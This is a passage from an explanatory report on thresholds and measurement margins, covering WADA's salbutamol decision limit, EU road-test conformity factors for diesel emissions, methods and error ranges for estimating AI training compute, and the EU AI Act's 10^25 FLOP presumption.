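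Most banned substances have no permitted level in sport. If a laboratory finds any amount in an athlete's sample, that is usually a violation, whether or not the athlete meant to take it. Duffy, Henderson and O’Brien (2023), in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*, describe the exceptions. For eight "threshold substances", mostly found in common medicines, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a maximum concentration in urine and then adds a guard band to allow for measurement error:

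decision limit = threshold + guard band.

The laboratory uses guarded rejection, as with the speeding ticket. It reports a positive result only if its reading is above the decision limit, so that it can be at least 95% confident that the true concentration exceeds the threshold.

The formula comes from a WADA technical document of 2022, which replaced a version from the year before, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*. It still appears in the German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances*, with the date 1 January 2026. The guard band is 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that WADA allows a laboratory. For salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses, the calculation is as follows:

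1. The threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml).
2. The largest standard uncertainty allowed is 10%, or 100 ng/ml at the threshold.
3. The guard band is 1.645 × 100 = 164.5 ng/ml.
4. The sum is 1,164.5 ng/ml, which WADA rounds up to 1,200.

Rounding makes the rule more lenient than 95% confidence requires. An athlete with exactly 1,000 ng/ml is now two standard deviations below the decision limit, so the chance of a false positive is about 2.3% instead of 5%. False negatives are much more common, and an athlete whose true level is 1,100 ng/ml tests below the decision limit 84% of the time.

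When a result exceeds the decision limit, the burden of proof shifts to the athlete, who can try to show that a permitted dose produced it. The rules restrict the inhaled dose, and the concentration in urine is only evidence of that dose. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, the authority must first establish a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which is more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An athlete rebutting a presumption needs only a balance of probability. For salbutamol, the expected evidence is a controlled study in which the athlete takes the permitted dose under supervision and doctors measure the concentration in the urine.

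In the best-known case, the British cyclist Chris Froome tested positive at the 2017 Vuelta a España. WADA (2018) gave his result as 1,428 ng/ml, after a correction for urine concentration. Cyclingnews' *WADA deny giving Chris Froome a legal loophole by avoiding pharmacokinetic study* reports that this correction for dehydration was new that winter.

Measurement error could hardly explain the result. If the standard uncertainty is 10% of the reading, a true level of 1,000 ng/ml would produce a reading that high about once in 700 tests. Froome instead had to show how his body could have reached that level on the dose then permitted, which was 1,600 micrograms in 24 hours with no more than 800 in any 12 hours.

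He succeeded without the controlled study. LawInSport's *WADA will not appeal UCI decision in Christopher Froome case* reports that WADA accepted that he had sharply increased his dose because of an illness and that the amount he excreted varied between occasions. WADA concluded that the result was "not inconsistent with" a permitted dose. That is a low standard, because a result can be consistent with both a permitted and a forbidden dose. WADA also acknowledged that athletes can, in rare cases, exceed 1,200 ng/ml without taking too much.

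The guard band allows for the laboratory's error in measuring the drug's concentration in urine, but not for the uncertain relation between that concentration and the dose. The test-ban dispute had a similar problem in converting magnitude to yield. WADA could have widened the guard band until it covered nearly everyone's metabolism, but that would have protected many athletes who had taken too much. It kept the narrow band and left athletes with unusual metabolisms to prove that they were exceptions. This compromise is reasonable for athletes who can afford experts, but Duffy and colleagues note that some cannot.

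Duffy and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that a low reading may come from an athlete who deliberately takes small doses or has nearly cleared a large one, and that a decision limit protects this athlete too.

### Nitrogen oxides on European roads

Under the Euro 6 standard, a diesel car may emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a petrol car up to 60. The European Parliament and the member states' governments set these limits in Regulation 715/2007. For years carmakers had to meet the limits only in a laboratory, and many diesel cars emitted several times the limit on the road. In 2016, a few months after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the European Commission introduced a test on public roads, with a portable instrument attached to the exhaust.

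Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so in Regulation 2016/646 the Commission multiplied the 80 mg limit by a "conformity factor". The final factor was to be 1.5, which is 1 plus a margin of 0.5 for the additional uncertainty of the portable equipment. The Commission promised to review the margin every year and revise it as the equipment improved. For the first few years carmakers could ask for a temporary factor of 2.1, which gave them time to adapt their cars.

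| Factor | Road ceiling for a diesel car | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 | September 2024 |

The factor of 1.5 never became compulsory, because the Commission lowered it to 1.43 in Regulation 2018/1832. Regulation 2023/443 then reduced it to 1.10, the current value. The next standard, Euro 7, applies to new models from 29 November 2026 and keeps the limits of 80 and 60 mg.

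Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which all restrict polluting traffic, asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors, arguing that the Commission had raised a limit that only the legislature could change. The court agreed on 13 December 2018. It held that the limits were an essential part of the law and that the Commission had no power to alter them through a multiplier. It added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. To avoid disruption, the court left the factors in force for up to a year after its judgment took effect.

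Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice, the higher court, set the judgment aside and dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible. It held that EU rules on approving new car models did not prevent the cities from restricting traffic, so the regulation did not directly concern them and they had no right to challenge it. It therefore did not decide whether the Commission had unlawfully raised the limit.

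The complaint was correct about the temporary factor of 2.1, which put the ceiling 88 mg above the limit. By the Commission's own division, 40 mg of this was for measurement error, which makes it a guard band. The other 48 mg was for the carmakers' convenience, a tolerance that let a car emit more than the law allowed.

The factor of 1.5 is less clear. If the margin of 40 mg was the right size for a 5% rate of false failures, the standard deviation would be about 24 mg. A car that truly emitted 80 mg would then fail one road test in 20, compared with half of them without a margin. But a car that emitted 110 mg would pass about two tests in three. A carmaker can test the same model many times, in the laboratory and on the road, so it knows the true emissions far better than anyone could learn from a single test. It could design a car to emit more than 80 mg and rely on the margin to pass.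 An American weapons laboratory could have used a published tolerance for slight breaches in the same way.

The same model partly supports the General Court's remark. Under the temporary factor, a car with a reading of 160 mg would pass. If its true emissions were 80 mg, a reading that high would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. Officials would therefore have had to approve the car despite strong evidence that it was over the limit.

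A margin also effectively raises the limit if instruments improve and the margin isn't reduced. If the standard deviation falls to 5 mg while the ceiling stays at 120 mg, a car that emits 110 mg passes 98% of the time. With the ceiling at 88 mg, the same car almost always fails. The reduction to 1.10 therefore removed most of the cities' grievance, although they had lost their case. A carmaker can now gain at most a few milligrams by aiming above the limit.

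In the Commission's defence, even 168 mg was far stricter than what many diesel cars had been emitting, and a test that failed half of all lawful cars would have been hard to introduce. The Commission could instead have kept the ceiling at 80 mg and left carmakers to design cars that emitted well below it. Warnke had wanted that solution for American nuclear tests, and it suits car approval rather well because the manufacturer is the one applying for approval. Carmakers would, however, have had to meet stricter engineering demands at short notice.

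### Who gains from a margin, and for how long

WADA and the Commission published their margins before anyone took a test, so every athlete and every carmaker faced the same rule. Iran could not count on consistent treatment. A US official dismissed an excess of 0.9 tonnes of heavy water as unimportant in February 2016, but a year later the United States insisted that no excess could stay in the country. Leaving the tolerance unwritten did have the advantage that Iran could not plan to use it. Publishing the margin is less of a problem in anti-doping than in car approval, because an athlete cannot easily predict the concentration of a drug in their urine and would be reckless to aim for 1,190 ng/ml.

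Both published margins favour the party being tested. An athlete above the decision limit can still explain the result, and one below it faces no further action. A car above the ceiling fails, however, and the carmaker cannot excuse it by pointing to an unusual engine. Missed doping violations mainly harm other competitors, who accept the same rules and may need the same protection. In Europe, city residents breathed the exhaust from cars that wrongly passed, and the Court of Justice held that their city governments could not challenge the margin.

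Only the EU's margin clearly shrank as instruments improved, because the Commission had tied it to a yearly review. WADA's decision limit for salbutamol is still 1,200 ng/ml, as it was in Froome's case. WADA bases the guard band on the largest uncertainty it allows, not on each laboratory's own, so if a laboratory halves its standard uncertainty to 50 ng/ml, an athlete with a true level of 1,100 ng/ml will test below that limit about 98% of the time instead of 84%.

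For substances without a threshold, any trace used to count as a positive, so the rules became harsher as instruments improved. Laboratories can now find traces small enough to come from contaminated meat or medicine. WADA has responded by setting minimum reporting levels for more than 30 of these substances. Duffy and colleagues explain that a laboratory reports a positive only if the sample's signal is stronger than that of a reference sample at 120% of the level.

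## How outsiders estimate training compute, and how far off they can be

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute from whatever evidence they can find. The main public source of these estimates is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database had compute values for only 44 of the 70 notable base models that appeared in 2023.

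Outsiders can usually estimate a model's training compute to within about 20% if the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data. If the only evidence is the model's test scores, the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, and occasionally by a factor of five.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text that developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual formula is

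*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A token counts again each time the model sees it. The six comes from two stages of work. To process a token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

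Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the formula to estimate the model's training compute at 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, *N* counts only the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, reports that the company's DeepSeek-V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. An analyst who used the total would overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of about 33.

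Published figures for parameters and tokens are usually accurate to within a few percent, so most of the error comes from the formula's factor of six operations per parameter per token. In its database documentation, Epoch AI counts the operations in each layer of the original Transformer, a small translation model from 2017, and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, which need almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of the parameters in a large model. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same text, which makes the estimate too low when the texts are long.

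If the errors in the inputs are independent, they combine on the logarithmic scale:

ln *F* = √((ln *F*₁)² + (ln *F*₂)² + …).

For example, if the parameter and token counts are each uncertain by a factor of 1.05 and the constant 6 by a factor of 1.15, the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.17. Most of that uncertainty comes from the constant, so more precise token counts would hardly help.

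### Multiplying chips by time

Compute also follows from the hardware:

*C* = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Epoch AI gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50% for large training runs.

OpenAI reported training its ImageGPT model for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that the chips averaged 30% of that speed, and multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

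If only the utilisation is unknown, and it lies between 30 and 50%, an analyst who assumes 39% is off by at most a factor of 1.3. But chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and developers do not always report which format they used. Epoch AI reckons that this omission alone could change the estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, by a factor of four. Reported figures can also differ in how they count the combined multiply-and-add that chips perform in a single step. Epoch AI counts it as two operations, so a developer who counts it as one will report half the compute.

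The reported running time may also include restarts, debugging and warm-up. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of emissions from AI training, allows for these by multiplying the calculated training time by a factor of at least one. An analyst who calculates compute from the reported time, and counts all of that time as useful training, will overestimate the compute.

Sometimes outsiders have only the cost of a run to work from. They divide it by the hourly price of a chip to get the chip-hours, then continue the calculation as before. At $2 an hour, a $30 million run on H100s, the standard Nvidia training chip of 2023 and 2024, would use 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 ×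 10^26 FLOP.

### Working backwards from test scores

If a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its hardware, analysts can use its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Models with more training compute generally score higher. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute.
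3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

If *p* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, the simplest such curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log *C* − *m*))),

where *m* is the logarithm of the compute at which models answer half the questions correctly and *k* is the steepness. Solving for compute gives log *C* = *m* + (1/*k*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

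The curve flattens near the top, so small errors in a high score become large errors in the compute estimate. On an invented benchmark with *m* = 24 and *k* = 2, a score of 80% implies 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and 82% implies 16% more compute. A score of 95% implies 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and 97% implies 85% more. A few badly worded questions could account for two points, and the best models tend to score near the top.

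To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
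| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Their spread corresponds to a factor of uncertainty of about five at 95% confidence, though this figure is based on only seven results. The method puts Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama above 10^25 FLOP, although both used less. A regulator who enforced a 10^25 limit with this method and simple acceptance would have falsely accused both developers.

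### DeepSeek: an estimate that outsiders can check

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, to calculate its training compute in two ways. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on just under 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The chips were H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the first calculation implies that they ran at 33% of peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has about twice the peak speed. Utilisation was about 17% of that higher peak, and neither percentage is suspicious.

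The result is less reassuring for analysts who know only the chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for H800s, lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the chip has slower memory and connections. The table applies the middle of each range, 23% and 39% respectively, to DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours.

| Assumed arithmetic | 23% utilisation | 39% utilisation |
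|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

All four guesses are defensible, but they range from 31% too low to 2.3 times too high. The peak speed is also debatable. Denain and Wu use 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 8-bit work on an H800, while the table uses about 2 × 10^15.

The check also depends on DeepSeek's honesty, since the company supplied both sets of figures. If it had used three times as many tokens as it reported in the stated time, the 8-bit utilisation would have been about 50%, which is high for an H800 but not impossible. If it had understated both the tokens and the chip-hours, the figures would still agree.

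The hardware formula can at least catch gross mistakes. *DeepResearchEval*, which tests AI research assistants, includes a claim that DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788 million chip-hours to train, a thousand times the true number. A human reviewer marked the claim as right, but an AI checker caught the error. Under the formula, that many chip-hours would imply about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times more than any training run on the public record.

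DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a harder case because it is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Rounding in the two published figures is too small to close that gap, but the estimate would exceed the threshold if the formula's factor of six should be 5% higher.

### What to count

Some of the disagreement about DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about what to count. The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and afterwards trained a single model to imitate them. If this later training took more than about 3% of the pre-training compute and counts towards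 the total, the model is above 10^25. DeepSeek also saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Repeating all the calculations that produce such results would raise the formula's multiplier from six to eight and the total to 1.3 × 10^25, and repeating about a tenth of them would be enough to cross the threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises a similar question about synthetic data: if a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, does the compute that trained the large model belong in the smaller one's total? Discarded runs and experiments could matter most. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Better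 measurement would not settle these questions, because two people with complete access to the developer's logs could count different things and arrive at totals several times apart.

### GPT-4.5: two methods, two answers

Epoch AI has more evidence about the machines that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about its training compute in FLOP. It gives low and high estimates (the 10th and 90th percentiles) for the number of H100 chips and the length of the run. The table adds Epoch's usual range for utilisation and treats the ends of that range as the same percentiles.

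| Input | Low | High | Factor either side of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.35 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.29 |

The middle values are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and 39%, which together give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.8 at 80% confidence, the level used for the ranges, or about 2.5 at 95%. Uncertainty about the number of chips contributes the most.

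The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25, a quarter as much. Both results are far above 10^25, but they fall on opposite sides of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the Biden administration used 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework to identify the models it wanted to control. With the errors estimated here, two sound methods would differ by a factor of four or more about 15% of the time, so the gap does not prove that either method is faulty.

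The hardware estimate is probably closer. The largest model in Epoch AI's reported tests of the benchmark method used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the method has to extrapolate to reach GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the computer engineer Glenn Lockwood's website, also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, though Tootoonchian may not have meant a tenfold increase in arithmetic operations. He also said that OpenAI had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough. This makes the chip count less certain, because Epoch AI's count relies heavily on one Microsoft site in Arizona.

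### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI's documentation defines three labels for training compute estimates by how far the true value may be from the estimate, at 90% confidence. Converting these ranges to 95% confidence makes them comparable with the uncertainty factors for nuclear yields.

| Label | Factor at 90% | Factor at 95% | 90% range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
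| Likely | 10 | 16 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 60 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The State Department's uncertainty factor for Soviet tests was about two. Even the best label here allows a larger error, but it covers everything from a figure the developer has published to one that depends on a guess about utilisation. A label also reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and training data size), so the compute estimate may be more accurate than its label suggests.

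In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It graded 9 of them high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Seven of the low-precision estimates rely on benchmark scores alone, and two more rely on them in part. Epoch AI gave no figure for eight of the speculative models, but included them because they performed well and their developers had the hardware for a training run of that size.

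Precision matters most close to the threshold. Fourteen of the listed models have estimates between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and eight of those estimates are low-precision. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they were above it. The true number of models above the threshold could therefore be quite a bit higher or lower than 33.

The two sets of labels do not match exactly. The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but the list labels it low-precision. With an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the probability that GPT-4 used more than 10^25 FLOP is about 70% if the uncertainty is a factor of 10 and 64% if it is a factor of 31. People who know the subject would probably give a higher probability, which suggests that the widest labels overstate the uncertainty.

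### Have later disclosures confirmed the estimates?

Cases in which outsiders published an estimate and the developer later revealed the true figure would provide a clean test, but they seem to be rare. Epoch AI's tests of the benchmark method are the closest substitute, but they probably overstate its accuracy. They use only models whose developers disclosed their compute, and closed models may differ from these in ways that affect the estimates.

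Inflection AI's announcements allow a partial check of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The company said that Inflection-2 had used 10^25 FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But Inflection-2.5 beat its predecessor on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute and listed it at 1.0 × 10^25. If this is right and the 40% is accurate, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate was at least 16% too low. That error would be small, but Inflection was also an outsider to OpenAI and may have relied on an estimate too. Epoch AI's assumption also determined whether Inflection-2.5 was on the list, since at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP it would have been left off.

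MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated that final training runs made up 23% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12% of Z.ai's. Because that proportion cannot exceed 100%, their estimates of what the final runs cost were at most about four times too low for MiniMax and eight times too low for Z.ai. The disclosures would not have exposed a smaller underestimate or an overestimate.

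### Biases that many estimates share

Analysts usually infer utilisation from similar training runs, so a mistake about what is typical affects many estimates at once. For example, an analyst who assumed the usual range of 30 to 50% for every H800 run, when the right range was 15 to 35%, would overestimate the compute used in all of them by a factor of about 1.7. American seismologists made the same kind of error when they applied a formula calibrated in Nevada to Soviet tests.

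Denain and Wu account for this by drawing a single utilisation value in each round of their simulation and applying it to every model, so that the uncertainty does not average out. But their article gives two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of about three. This uncertainty will have a larger effect on estimates of total compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

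Wang and colleagues estimated the emissions from training 5,227 open models and reported an uncertainty of 40% in the total. If the errors in the individual estimates were independent, they would mostly cancel, unless a few very large models accounted for most of the emissions. Much of the 40% therefore probably comes from assumptions shared by many of the estimates.

Developers keep finding ways to get higher benchmark scores from the same compute, so an analyst who calibrates the curves on older models will overestimate the compute used by newer, more efficient ones. Epoch AI reduced this bias by calibrating only on models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But in late 2024, the methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, abruptly changed the relation between compute and scores. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute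 needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though it warns that the figure depends on the benchmark and on limited data. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but very likely used less compute, so an analyst working from those scores alone would have ranked their compute in the wrong order. Epoch AI therefore does not use the method on reasoning models.

Several estimates can also depend on the same earlier estimate. Epoch AI estimates the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by comparison with GPT-4, and then uses 3.5 Sonnet to estimate that of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. An error in the GPT-4 estimate could therefore affect all four, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that any of them is right. If the benchmark-based estimates on the list were all double the true values, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP,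 would fall below the threshold.

Like the bias at the Soviet test site, these biases push many estimates in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. They are in some respects easier to correct, because every open model with published training details provides a new calibration point, whereas seismologists waited years for one good Soviet test of known yield. But the relation between compute and scores changes every year, so an old calibration may no longer apply, while the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same throughout the dispute. Closed developers may also use more efficient methods than open ones, much as the mantle under Kazakhstan differed from that under Nevada. A developer can also change its training methods and choose which scores to publish, whereas the Soviet government could not change the mantle. Utilisation is simpler to settle, since an inspector with access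 to the training logs could calculate it directly.

### The closed models of 2026

In late September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or the developers of larger models have not disclosed enough for an estimate, and outsiders cannot tell which from public information.

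Even the figure for Grok 4 is poorly supported. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours, largely from statements by xAI that it describes as "often vague". According to one of these statements, reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Converting that ratio into an amount requires knowing how much Grok 3 used on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts Grok 3's total training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning was 1% of that, Grok 4 used 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP on it. If it was 10%, Grok 4 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 3's entire training.

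The two published figures for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. Doing some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic would explain this, as would a modest error in either figure. Epoch AI calculated its estimate of the run's electricity use, 310 gigawatt-hours, from the chip-hours, so it can't be used to check them. A metered figure from the power supplier would be an independent check.

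For the newest closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6, outsiders have little evidence of training compute except the developers' total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic's at 1.19 million, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power.

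At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed about a fifth of OpenAI's chips or a little over a quarter of Anthropic's. Informal guesses that Claude Mythos was trained with around 10^27 FLOP rest on this sort of arithmetic. Both companies had enough chips for such a run, but they also use those chips to serve customers and run experiments. A 90-day run would have come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP if OpenAI had used a tenth of its chips, and about 2.7 × 10^27 if it had used half. How a company divides up its chips is therefore more uncertain than how many it has.

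## The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP: self-estimates and a rebuttable presumption

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers rather than outside parties must estimate the training compute of their models, and they must notify the European Commission if the total is above 10^25 FLOP. A developer may exceed this threshold by any amount, but must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

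A developer can therefore break the law by failing to notify or by neglecting these duties, but not by exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Mistakes also have milder consequences than in the test-ban dispute. An overestimate leads to unnecessary safety work, and an underestimate lets a powerful model reach the market without that work.

### The presumption and the duty to notify

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are hard to judge before people start using a model, so the Act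 presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and provides for the threshold to change over time.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

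The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk. Outsiders could use this list as a rough check on their compute estimates, although a model might be missing because its provider had rebutted the presumption.

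### Rebutting the presumption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that safeguards make a dangerous model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the provider's duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The standard is demanding, because the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

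The burden of proof shifts much as it does in the anti-doping rule for salbutamol, except that WADA first adds a guard band to its limit and the EU does not.

Providers just above the threshold probably have the best chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the standard it compares models against rises as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. That gap is a reasonable argument for rebuttal, but compute alone cannot decide the question, because newer training methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

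The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reprints. These include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, as well as compute. The Commission can therefore designate a very capable model that appears to fall just below the threshold without proving that it used more than 10^25 FLOP.

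The two kinds of designation have different consequences. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties date from the moment the model met the condition, and it may be fined. If the Commission designates a model on the basis of Annex XIII, the duties begin when it informs the provider.

### What counts towards the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two public sets of guidelines for counting compute, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the other a draft from the European Commission. In its final guidelines, the Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

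| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
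| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

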